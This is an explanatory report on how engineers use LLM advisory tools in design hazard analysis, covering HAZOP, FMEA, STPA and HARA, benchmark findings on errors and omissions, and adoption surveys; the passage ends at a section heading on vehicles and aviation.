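# Human reliance on advisory AI tools in engineering safety analysis: adoption and effectiveness

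## How hazards are found in a design and what an AI adviser adds

Hazard analysis is the structured search for dangers in the design of a machine, plant or vehicle. Engineers do most of it before anything is built, when a correction only requires redrawing a diagram. They meet to review the drawings and fill in a table of hazards, with the causes, consequences and safeguards for each. Since about 2023, they have also been able to ask a large language model (LLM) to suggest entries for the table. An LLM is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write answers to questions. Software used this way is called an advisory tool because a person decides which of its suggestions enter the analysis. It matters both whether engineers use such tools and whether their analyses improve when they do.

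This report does not cover software that detects problems as they happen, such as control-room alarms in a running plant or cameras that spot workers without helmets on a building site. A control-room operator often learns within minutes whether an alarm was true. A design analyst, however, has to judge whether something could happen in a system that may not exist yet.

### One tank, four methods

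A household hot-water tank that fills from the mains illustrates the vocabulary. Because the water is under pressure, it can pass 100ºC without boiling. If the tank then splits, some of the water turns to steam at once and the tank explodes. The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* calls for layers of protection against this. A thermostat holds the water at around 60ºC. If the thermostat fails, a cut-out stops the heating until somebody resets the cut-out by hand. If the cut-out fails as well, a relief valve opens, normally at no more than 90ºC, and lets the hot water out through a pipe to a safe place.

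A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In a household hot-water tank, stored water above 100ºC is a hazard. A thermostat with its contacts stuck together is a cause, the burst tank and the scalded householder are consequences, and the cut-out and the relief valve are safeguards. People confuse these categories in practice. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give "brake failure" as a typical example of a cause that beginners list as a hazard. Other guides define the categories differently, so two competent analyses of the same tank may use different words even where they agree about the tank.

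**HAZOP** (hazard and operability study) is a team method from the chemical industry. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the British company ICI developed it in the early 1960s after finding that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who attended. *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), published by the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, for hazardous plants, describes a team of five to eight people who take one pipe or vessel at a time and apply guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS and REVERSE. For the tank, MORE temperature leads the team to consider the stuck thermostat, the burst, and whether the cut-out and the valve are enough. REVERSE flow leads them to consider hot water pushing back into the cold main, which a check valve prevents. LESS temperature matters because *Legionella* bacteria can grow in water stored below 60ºC. The team records each problem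 and names a person to deal with it, but does not stop to solve it.

**FMEA** (failure modes and effects analysis) goes through the components instead. For example, the thermostat can stick on or off, and the relief valve can leak or jam shut. For each failure, the analyst fills in a row describing the effect on the rest of the system, without needing to say why the part failed. FMEA is weak at finding combinations of failures, as the NSW guidelines point out. A jammed relief valve has no effect on a tank whose thermostat works, so its row looks harmless. The tank explodes only if the thermostat sticks on, the cut-out fails and the valve jams together, and no single row covers that combination.

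In **STPA** (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the analyst diagrams who or what controls what, lists the commands, and asks when each would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways a command can be unsafe: it is missing when needed; it comes when it should not; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The thermostat's command to heat is dangerous when it continues after the water is hot enough. The analyst then looks for causes, some of which involve no broken part. If the sensor sits low in the tank, where cold water enters, the thermostat can work as specified while the water at the top overheats. People also count as controllers, so the analysis has a separate entry for the householder who repeatedly resets the cut-out without finding out why it tripped.

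**HARA** (hazard analysis and risk assessment) is the car industry's procedure under ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers identify hazardous events and rate each one for severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the harm). They then use a table in the standard to convert the three ratings into a level from A, the least critical, to D, or into a category below A that needs only ordinary quality management. The same questions can be asked about a domestic hot-water tank, although HARA isn't used for those. A burst would cause severe injury, somebody is at home for much of the day, and hardly anyone could get out of the way. Scalding water from a tap is more controllable, since an adult can pull a hand back. Looking up the level is mechanical,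 but *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the ratings rest on expert judgment about traffic, vehicle dynamics and human reactions.

The methods overlap only partly. FMEA will list a dripping relief valve, which is unreliable but fairly safe. STPA is more likely to find the badly placed sensor, which is unsafe even though it works reliably. A slide from INCOSE, the systems engineering society, sorts the methods in much the same way. Leveson and Thomas go further and write that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more. That claim deserves some caution because Leveson originated STPA. For *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Becker, Brewer and colleagues ran HAZOP and STPA separately on the same steering systems and merged the results. They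 reasoned that either method might identify hazards the other missed, or that the two might confirm each other.

### What the tool receives, what it returns and who decides

One of the first published trials of an LLM in this role also used a water heater. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) gave ChatGPT a short text that named the parts (controller, heater, tank, thermometer), explained how they interact, stated some assumptions, and defined the dangerous event as water leaving the tank at more than 90ºC. They then asked the STPA questions one at a time, such as whether the controller's signal to the heater could lead to that event if it came too early. ChatGPT answered each question with a yes or no and a paragraph of reasons. To one question about the valve that lets cold water in, it correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve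 has no effect on the temperature, when cold water cools the tank. The analyst reads the answers and writes the analysis. Diemert and Weber did not expect every answer to be right, and thought a wrong one could still be useful if it exposed a gap in the system description.

Newer tools automate more of the sequence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a system description into a full draft STPA, from losses through hazards and unsafe control actions to the constraints that would prevent them. Ordinary code, not the LLM, creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The LLM must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording or citations of unverified standards, and the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email while errors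 remain. The engineer can override that block by typing a justification, which the tool records.

The input for HARA is more like a form. Wu and colleagues tested LLMs on cases with eleven input fields, including the manoeuvre, road layout, weather and vehicle speeds. The models had to return the hazardous event, the people at risk, the three ratings, a safety goal and a few other items.

People want an AI adviser partly because identifying hazards without one is exhausting. The NSW guidelines acknowledge that the process becomes tedious and advise keeping sessions to half a day. In *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety attributes missed hazards to tiredness, time pressure, faulty memory of past incidents, deference to the senior person present, and the difficulty of imagining anything outside one's own experience.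 An LLM does not get tired, and it produces suggestions very cheaply. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails and got 1,159 hazards from an LLM within minutes, for less than two dollars. They merged these into 50 under human supervision. People still judged which hazards were relevant and how severe they were. The tool therefore moves the analyst's effort from thinking of hazards towards judging them, which is a different skill and prone to different errors.

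### What can happen to a flag

A flag is one hazard, cause or design weakness that the tool presents to the analyst. It may be right or wrong, and the analyst may accept or reject it. The analyst may also find or miss hazards that the tool did not flag.

| The tool | The analyst | Outcome | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | accepts | The hazard enters the analysis | "Limescale can jam the relief valve" goes into the table |
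| Correct flag | rejects | Under-use of the tool | The analyst strikes it out because the valve is new |
| Wrong flag | accepts | Commission error | "The cut-out resets itself" goes in, although this model does not |
| Wrong flag | rejects | Some reading time lost | The analyst checks the data sheet and strikes it out |
| No flag | finds the hazard | Independent discovery | The analyst thinks of the householder who keeps resetting the cut-out |
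| No flag | misses the hazard | Omission error, if the tool's silence was the reason | Nobody thinks of the householder |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's correct flags, rejecting its wrong ones and still searching for hazards it didn't flag. Over-reliance covers both errors in the table: accepting a wrong flag, and ending the search because the tool's list looked complete. The condition in the last row is needed because people also missed hazards before they had tools, and a single analysis cannot show whether the analyst would have thought of the householder alone. To separate over-reliance from ordinary oversights, any measure of reliance has to include a comparison with people who had no tool.

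### Why there is no answer key

The table refers to correct flags, but nobody can look up which flags are correct for a design that is not yet in use. Leveson and Thomas argue that software has made systems so complex that it is much harder than it used to be to anticipate all their behaviour before operation, although they also hold that STPA can uncover early some of the surprises that engineers once met only in use. One of their cases is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. By their account, no component had failed. The signals were expected, but the software requirements did not mention them.

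A method cannot guarantee that an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, and the tool from Tetteh and colleagues forces an entry for every one of them, but that covers only the controllers and commands that somebody put into the model. If an analyst leaves the householder out of the tank diagram, the analysis has no entry for resetting the cut-out, however thoroughly the rest is filled in.

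Analysts also choose which events an analysis covers. Diemert and Weber ended their description with a sentence telling ChatGPT that there were no more dangerous events. In earlier trials without that sentence, ChatGPT had added others, such as the water freezing. That flag is probably a distraction for a heated flat, but in a holiday cabin, freezing water could burst a pipe. The number of hazards also depends on how finely one divides them. Hong and colleagues had 1,159 or 50 for the same app, and Leveson and Thomas advise grouping system-level hazards once the list grows beyond about seven to ten. Researchers therefore score an analysis against a reference list drawn up by experts, and a flag missing from that list may be the tool's mistake or the experts' omission.

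Experts do not fully agree either, often for good reasons. In a study by Wu and colleagues, two functional-safety engineers trained together and then reviewed each case. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Every case concerned the same malfunction, unintended drive force, so agreement on a more varied set could well be lower. Becker and colleagues show where such differences come from. When a car steers itself and the driver is supposed to supervise, controllability depends on whether the driver is paying attention, and the study treats attentive and inattentive drivers as separate scenarios. An analyst who has to give one rating must pick an assumption, and a colleague who picks the other has not made an error. The same happens with the tank when one engineer dismisses three simultaneous failures as too unlikely to record and another remembers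 that no one has serviced a relief valve like this in ten years.

### Why a miss usually costs more than a false flag

Several people still review a hazard that was wrongly flagged in the table. In the NSW guidelines' worked example of an invented refinery, the team asks whether the condenser needs a backup supply of cooling water. A more detailed analysis later finds that it does not, and the idea is dropped after taking up some engineering time. A missed hazard has no row in the table, so no later step is guaranteed to catch it. It is then built into the equipment and software, where it is expensive to correct and may injure people if no one notices it. The Western Australian regulator warns that an inadequate HAZOP can lead to incidents with serious consequences.

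This usually holds, with two qualifications. First, safeguards can introduce new hazards. The same refinery team proposes a surge tank to give the hot oil room to expand, then realises that the tank needs a vent, which can let in moisture, and that wet oil can cause a steam explosion on reheating. A safeguard added in response to a false flag carries that sort of risk without protecting against anything. Second, false flags add up. At one minute each, the 1,159 suggestions for the hiking app would take more than nineteen hours to read, or roughly five half-day sessions, and the analyst would have spent none of that time looking for what the tool left out.

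## What AI tools find, invent and miss

Researchers usually test an advisory tool on its raw output, before an engineer has corrected anything. In SAFARI, the most detailed recent test, Wu and colleagues used 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified engineers had carried out for real car projects. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unintended drive force, in a different driving situation. The models received the malfunction as input and had to describe and rate its consequences, so the test does not show whether they would have identified the malfunction without being given it.

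### Describing a hazard and rating it

Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through 1,000 test cases. Each model saw three similar solved cases before answering and did the whole test twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first. A tenth LLM compared the models' descriptions with the engineers' own and scored them from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 answers, the tenth LLM's scores correlated closely with those of certified engineers (0.81 to 0.95).

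The models did very well at naming the people at risk, mostly scoring above 0.9, but this was easy because the input form already lists the other road user and whether a driver is on board. For the hazardous event itself, the chain from malfunction to accident in that situation, no model scored above 0.2, or about 1.8 on the original five-point scale. The models therefore did poorly at description too, although Wu and colleagues conclude that LLMs write plausible hazard descriptions and mainly fail at rating.

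One of their examples suggests that the low scores probably reflect missing detail more often than wrong hazards. The expert wrote that the car unexpectedly generates drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and rear-ends the vehicle ahead. An engineer would recognise these as the same accident, but the model left out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver could still stop. The printed summary of the scenario gives the distance but not the slope, so the model may have had no information about the hill.

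The ratings are a clearer failure. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each possible rating, macro-F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with the share of true cases it caught. It averages these scores so that rare ratings count as much as common ones. For comparison, they wrote a few crude rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

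| Rating | Best LLM run | Simple rules | LLM runs that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Resulting safety level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

Of the three ratings, the model was least accurate on controllability. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid the harm, which resulted in level B. The model rated the situation as nearly uncontrollable, and that error alone raised the result to level D.

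An error in the other direction is more dangerous, because it can put a serious hazard in the category below level A. The models wrongly put 14.9% of the more serious cases in that bottom category when they answered directly, and 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning first. Yet several models got more cases right overall when they wrote out their reasoning, including in the best run, which got 53.3% right. This is probably because the bottom category is very common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often gets more cases right while dismissing more of the serious hazards. Anyone choosing a setting by percentage correct would therefore have picked the one that misses more serious hazards.

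These results cover one malfunction, and stronger models have come out since. They are still better evidence than most of what came before.

### What the earlier studies counted

Earlier studies used older models and counted different things, so their percentages do not form a trend.

The water-heater trial by Diemert and Weber used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3. Its best-known result is that 64% of 78 answers contained useful information. An answer counted if the two reviewers marked at least one word of it as correct and useful, though every answer that counted had at least 23 such words. By the same rule, 59% of the answers contained something incorrect. Measured by words, 35% of the text was correct and useful, 38% was correct but not useful, and most of the rest was wrong. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex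 version, which was still far simpler than a real plant. ChatGPT's task was also easier than an analyst's, because each question already contained a possible cause for it to check.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction in a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas. This is the figure usually cited for ChatGPT-4, but it does not on its own distinguish corrections of clumsy wording from corrections of false hazards.

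John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, got less out of ChatGPT the same year. *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) describes how he uploaded the handbook and asked for the hazards of a communications satellite. ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a malfunctioning thermal control system. Beginners make the same mistake when they call "brake failure" a hazard. After 22 prompts and two hours, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards but still lacked others from the human list. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part and another 10 to 20 to do it. He tested only one system and deliberately used plain prompts, so a more careful user might have done better.

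*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, but all four models scored above 86% on a measure of textual similarity. Presumably a model's sentence about a blocked valve looks much like the expert's even if it gives a consequence that could not happen. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which fewer than 13 would be valid even at the 37% rate.

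Siddique credits this HAZOP study to "Qi et al.", but the journal record names Lee, Park, Oh and Ma. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead used ChatGPT for an STPA of emergency braking and of a system that manages electricity demand. It concluded that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to use without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each did an STPA alone.

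Since then, output has grown faster than anyone's ability to check it. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes and note that there are few industrial HAZOPs to test them against. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) includes an AI agent's HAZOP of an ammonia plant, with 72 scenarios and 46 recommended actions. Every entry is marked "proposed" because no HAZOP team has met to review it. When Tetteh and colleagues had models from five vendors carry out standard STPAs, the thoroughness of the results varied more than threefold between vendors, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous design.

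### The study with 80% less time and 20% more hazards

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) reports the result most favorable to AI tools in this literature. Two groups, each of four safety engineers, did a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of the same automatic emergency braking system. One group worked by hand, and the other used an unnamed generative AI tool and reviewed its output at every step. The manual group reached 80% coverage in 100 hours, while the AI group reached 100% in 20 hours.

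A large time saving is believable, but with one group on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the people. The coverage figures are much harder to believe. Coverage has to be a share of some reference list, and Abbaspour and colleagues do not describe one or say who did the counting. A score of exactly 100% suggests that the reference was either the AI group's own list or the two lists pooled. If it was the AI group's own list, that group was bound to score 100%. If it was the pooled list, four engineers worked by hand for 100 hours and found no hazard that the AI group missed, which would be surprising. (Going from 80 to 100 would also be 25% more hazards, not 20%.) Abbaspour and colleagues report no check that the extra hazards were valid, and they do not print the manual group's list.

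The paper includes the AI group's tables, which list 18 hazardous scenarios. Some are close to duplicates. For example, a "delayed response" and a "sluggish response" in applying the brakes are separate rows with the same safety goal. The scenarios also omit one of the 19 malfunctions in an earlier table, braking that stops too late, yet the analysis received 100% for coverage. A car that keeps braking after the danger has passed could cause the driver behind to run into it. The engineers may have had a reason to drop this malfunction, but the paper gives none, although its own procedure requires every fault to lead to at least one hazard.

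The result therefore suggests, at most, that engineers with a tool can fill in a HARA table much faster. It does not support a claim of 20% more valid hazards.

### What the errors look like on the tank

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering and found that the same problems recur. The household hot-water tank can illustrate them.

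A generic entry would be "Component failure may lead to unsafe conditions; carry out regular maintenance." This is true of any machine, so the engineer learns nothing about the tank from it. Safeguards can be generic too. Most of those in the HAZOP worksheets that Lee and colleagues examined were procedures. For the tank, a procedure might be advising the householder to check the temperature, whereas an engineer would fit a relief valve. Forms with a slot for everything may encourage generic entries. When Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool on itself, the LLM filled all 156 slots for unsafe control actions and marked none as not applicable. An engineer would normally expect a few not to apply, since a one-off command, for example, cannot last too long.

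An invented entry would be "If the level sensor fails, the tank may run dry" when the tank has no level sensor. Many industrial tanks do have one, so the entry sounds sensible and a tired reviewer could easily accept it. Thomas noticed one way a tool can invent entries: ChatGPT appeared to combine exact phrases from published STPA examples, some of them outdated or wrong, without naming the source. Neither Diemert and Weber nor Wu and colleagues counted inventions separately from other mistakes, so their figures do not show how common inventions are.

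A tool would be wrong to rate a burst tank as easily controllable on the grounds that the householder can switch off the heater, because the householder doesn't know that the water is above 100ºC. In the car industry's table, the highest rating on all three scales gives level D, and rating only controllability as easy instead lowers the result to B. LLMs may also describe likelihood imprecisely. Diemert and Weber noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" as synonyms, but an engineer deciding whether to fit a second safeguard needs to distinguish them.

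An omission is harder to illustrate because there is no entry to show. A tool might go through the tank's faults one by one, as an FMEA does, and never mention the combination of faults that bursts it. There is some evidence that LLMs are weak at combinations, although it comes from monitoring, not design. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave sensor readings to five models, including GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B. The models were nearly perfect when one reading was over its limit. When several readings were high but each was under its limit, none gave a precautionary warning.

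### Omissions caused by the question

An LLM can also leave out a hazard that it would have reported if the user had asked differently. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this to the experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios. Each described a small growth in the lung, called a nodule, and a second finding that could kill the patient, such as trapped air compressing the lung. Shin gave the scenarios to four models with three different instructions. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, and two Claude models in 48% and 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them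 mentioned it, as instructed. The second result is more worrying because a doctor could easily ask for a work-up without meaning to exclude anything. The models also completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone.

Larger and newer models did not reliably fix the problem. GPT-5 left out the dangerous second finding in every usable answer, although only nine pairs of answers were usable for the work-up instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases despite the narrow instructions. In a separate trial with 24 scenarios, a second model reread each case with an open-ended instruction and found every omitted finding. It raised three false alerts on 24 similar cases with no dangerous second finding.

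These radiology cases were artificial, and two LLMs judged the answers. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous. The closest observation from hazard analysis is informal. ChatGPT raised a freezing hazard in Diemert and Weber's early trials, before they ruled out further dangerous events. A narrow question could have the same effect in an analysis of the household tank. If an engineer asks what might heat the water above 100ºC, the answer should include the thermostat and the cut-out. It may omit *Legionella*, even if the tool would have included the bacteria in an answer about everything that could go wrong.

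Asking broad questions also has drawbacks. Shin showed models chest images with no foreign objects. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images when asked to describe anything unexpected, but in none when asked to count ribs. If hazard analysis works the same way, narrow questions will lead to more missed hazards and broad questions to more invented ones. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* notes that a single broad prompt such as "list hazards" also tends to produce inconsistently structured answers. Some newer tools divide the analysis into steps with checkpoints.

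### What a score for the output leaves out

Suppose one tool raises ten flags about the tank, all correct and all already in the engineer's notes. Another raises thirty, of which six are valid, and one of the six points out something the engineer missed, that the householder keeps resetting the cut-out. Although the first tool is 100% accurate and the second 20%, only the second can improve this engineer's analysis, provided the engineer reads all thirty flags and recognises the one that matters.

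The percentage of valid entries also does not measure how many hazards the tool missed. A HAZOP worksheet in which 37% of the scenarios are valid may have missed two hazards or fifty. Comparing the output with a reference list helps, but it can underrate the tool. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores generated scenarios by their resemblance to past events, and acknowledges that a plausible event of a new kind will therefore score badly. Testing on published examples can overrate the tool. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on those examples, in which case it will perform better in the test than on a company's confidential design.

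Siddique argues that a correct-looking but incomplete list is more dangerous than a wrong one. Under the current rules for approving engineering software, such a list does not count as a malfunction. Whether it does harm depends on the engineer, who may use it as a starting point or stop searching when it ends. A test of the tool's raw output cannot measure this effect because no engineer takes part.

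## Who uses the tools and for which tasks

Adoption figures are easier to interpret when sorted into four stages, since a company can pay for an advisory tool for years without changing a single drawing based on its advice.

| Stage | With the hot-water tank | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The manufacturer has a tool that suggests hazards | Products on sale, licences |
| Occasional use | An engineer asks it about relief valves before a meeting | Engineers' answers to a survey |
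| Use within the formal analysis | The team reviews the tool's flags and enters the good ones in the HAZOP table | Company procedures, finished worksheets |
| Design change | The tool flags limescale, and the manufacturer fits a valve that the householder can test | Drawing revisions that somebody can trace back to a flag |

Companies do not always go through these stages in order, because engineers can open a public chatbot before their employer has decided anything. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them, who leads a digital platform at a national ministry, said that 94% of his organisation's staff used generative AI every day while the relevant policies were still being written.

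### Workplace safety programmes

The largest of the recent surveys covers workplace safety. Wolters Kluwer's *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026) gives results from 1,053 people who work in environment, health and safety (EHS), operations or risk management in the United States. About 20% reported extensive use of AI in EHS programmes, and 62% reported moderate or limited use. Wolters Kluwer ran the survey with the National Safety Council, an American non-profit. The company sells software to this market and benefits if most employers appear to use AI already, but it also reported that 65% of respondents see over-reliance on AI as a key risk.

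Even for workplace safety, the answers are hard to interpret. "Moderate or limited" could mean weekly use or a single trial. Only 11% of respondents reported fully digital EHS systems, so at least 45% of those who reported extensive AI use still had some manual or paper processes.

More importantly, EHS programmes mostly protect people in existing workplaces. EHS staff deal with work permits, emergency plans and health monitoring, and are more likely to identify blocked exits or unguarded machines than flaws in a drawing. A safety manager could truthfully report extensive use of AI without ever having seen a HAZOP table. The survey therefore measures access and general use in workplace programmes, and gives almost no information about how many engineers use AI to analyse designs.

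### More drafting than checking

Requirements engineering is a closer comparison. Requirements engineers write down what a system must do before anyone builds it, and their documents include the safety requirements that come from a hazard analysis.

*Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners between November 2024 and March 2025. Of the respondents, 66% had used generative AI to specify requirements, about 42% to analyse or negotiate them, 39% to validate them and 14% to manage them. Someone who had tried a chatbot once could answer yes, so these figures don't show how many people use the tools regularly. About 130 people started the survey and only 57 finished it. Most were in Europe and more than half had worked in IT or software, so the percentages may not apply to engineers in other fields, such as pressure vessel design.

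Validation is the task most like hazard analysis, because it includes looking for what is missing or contradictory. Fewer people had used AI for validation than for drafting, but those who did generally found it useful for spotting inconsistent and incomplete requirements. The lower use may therefore partly reflect habit, or that drafting is an obvious task to give a chatbot.

*AI for Requirements Engineering* (2025) adds some detail on how people and tools divide the work. Of the 55 software practitioners in this survey, 32 used AI for requirements. The largest group by industry, nine people, worked in the automotive sector, but only one respondent had the job title of requirements engineer. The survey asked who makes the decisions in each of several dozen activities:

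- People and AI worked together in 54.4% of cases.
- AI worked alone in 5.4%.
- AI checked a decision that a person had already made in 4.4% to 6.2%, depending on the phase of the work.

Most of the rest was human-only work. The rarest pattern, or nearly the rarest, is therefore for the engineer to finish first and then use the tool to look for omissions. The survey concludes that AI works best as a collaborator, but it measured only what people do and think. Nobody compared the quality of the requirements each pattern produced.

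Of the 32 users, 26 reported that people review and approve the AI's suggestions. Only 12 kept records of which requirements AI had generated, so most of these teams would have difficulty finding out later what the tool had contributed.

### What holds engineers back

Respondents to the survey by Hess and colleagues most often gave ethical and legal concerns as their reason for not using generative AI, followed by lack of knowledge, weak support from their organisation and poor results. Interviews show more clearly how these obstacles arise on a project.

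**Checking AI output takes time.** Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten practitioners in regulated industries, including aerospace, medical devices and cars, who had used AI to turn written requirements into design diagrams. This is a drafting task, although the diagrams can feed into later safety work. Seven still used such tools and three had stopped. One of the seven, a telecoms engineer, described a design phase that should have taken two weeks but took nearly six because of the checking. Another participant, in industrial automation, said that double-checking took longer than doing the work by hand. These are recollections, and nobody timed the same task with and without a tool.

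**Engineers cannot trace the output to its source.** An automotive engineer in the same study found that a diagram lacked interactions between the braking system and the central controller, with no indication that anything was missing. Teams responded by manually linking every element of a diagram to a written requirement. One participant's team does not show AI output to outsiders because the team cannot explain it.

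Many of the ten wanted tools that do this linking automatically, so that an engineer could click on a component and see the sentence it came from. That would speed up checks of what is in the diagram, but it would not expose the missing brake interaction, because the diagram doesn't contain it. To find that, somebody has to look for each requirement in the diagram. Shah and colleagues attribute the delays to a lack of explanations, but better explanations would probably remove only part of the checking.

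**Design data are confidential.** *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies. Some of these companies restrict what information may leave their premises, so they often have to run smaller models on their own computers. Interviewees found these less capable than large cloud models. The AI also performs worse on in-house languages, components and protocols, which are rare in its training data.

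*Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from 33 interviews at 28 organisations. Interviewees also described scattered data and old design software that AI tools cannot easily connect to. Most companies gave AI narrow tasks and had people validate the results. NASA and GE Vernova, which makes power-generation equipment, took part, but that does not show that either uses AI for hazard analysis. Eight of the 28 organisations develop AI or design software, so they have reason to be optimistic.

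The case closest to hazard analysis comes from a safety-regulated company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues. The company built a set of AI agents that broke malfunctions down into scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. These tasks make up a good part of a HARA team's work. A person evaluated only the final result, because the company did not want people to bias the earlier steps. The system never left the experimental stage, because safety-related use required documented limits on its behaviour and it could give different answers to the same question.

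The companies in this study found it easier to use AI for code, where they could run tests and automatic checks on the output. Those checks miss errors of meaning but catch many others with little effort. A hazard table cannot be compiled or run, so the high adoption figures from software development are a poor guide to how quickly hazard analysts will adopt AI.

*Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes* (O'Neil, Lock and colleagues, 2025) reports many obstacles to early adoption. The study, presented at the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, looks at engineering practitioners in the UK and US and covers generative AI in safety-critical work. O'Neil, Lock and colleagues want safety engineers to learn how to assess a proposal to use AI, a skill that matters most before a tool enters the formal analysis.

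### Process plants

Until recently, few AI tools were available for HAZOP. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) found that only two of 18 products used AI. The other sixteen offered templates or libraries of standard causes and guide words. One of the two AI products, SALUS HAZOP AI, used LLMs and was free, but users complained of invented output and of having to type in descriptions of the equipment. The other, HAZOP Assistant, cost at least $5,000 a month. It traced the effects of a fault through a model of the plant's equipment and flows, but its users still needed experienced people to interpret complex scenarios. More products have probably appeared since 2024, and a general-purpose chatbot can now do some of the same work.

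The most detailed industrial example also involves HAZOP Assistant. Vysus Group's *Digital HAZOP Assistant achieves time savings for major oil and gas operator* describes a trial for an unnamed operator on a new gas compression platform in the Middle East, at an early design stage. Vysus, which developed the tool with Kairos Technology, reports that the tool found up to 70% of scenarios before the workshop and saved 35% of the time. The workshop took four days, while a traditional one typically takes six to eight.

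The 35% appears to refer to workshop days, since four days is a third less than six. But two modellers had first spent a month building the model of the platform, which is about 40 person-days if they worked full time. Saving two to four days for a team of five to eight people is only 10 to 32 person-days. The first study may therefore have taken more work in total, although the operator can reuse the model, and the specialists in a HAZOP workshop may be harder to schedule than modellers.

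The 70% is also hard to interpret. The operator had already done a traditional HAZOP of the same platform, and Vysus does not say whether the modellers had seen it. Vysus gives no count of missed hazards or false flags, though it lists better filtering of the tool's "extensive results" as future work. The trial used the tool in a structured workshop on a real design, which is close to formal use, but Vysus does not report that the operator made the tool part of its normal procedure.

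Other "case studies" are further from practice. Refining India (2025) includes one on a fictitious company's acrylic resin plant. Alhadiyah, an engineer at Petrochemical Industries Co. in Kuwait, illustrates AI in HAZOP with a simulated polystyrene plant from earlier research rather than one of his employer's plants. Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted an AI assistant from Honeywell, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), but the assistant predicts alarms in running plants.

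### Vehicles and aviation

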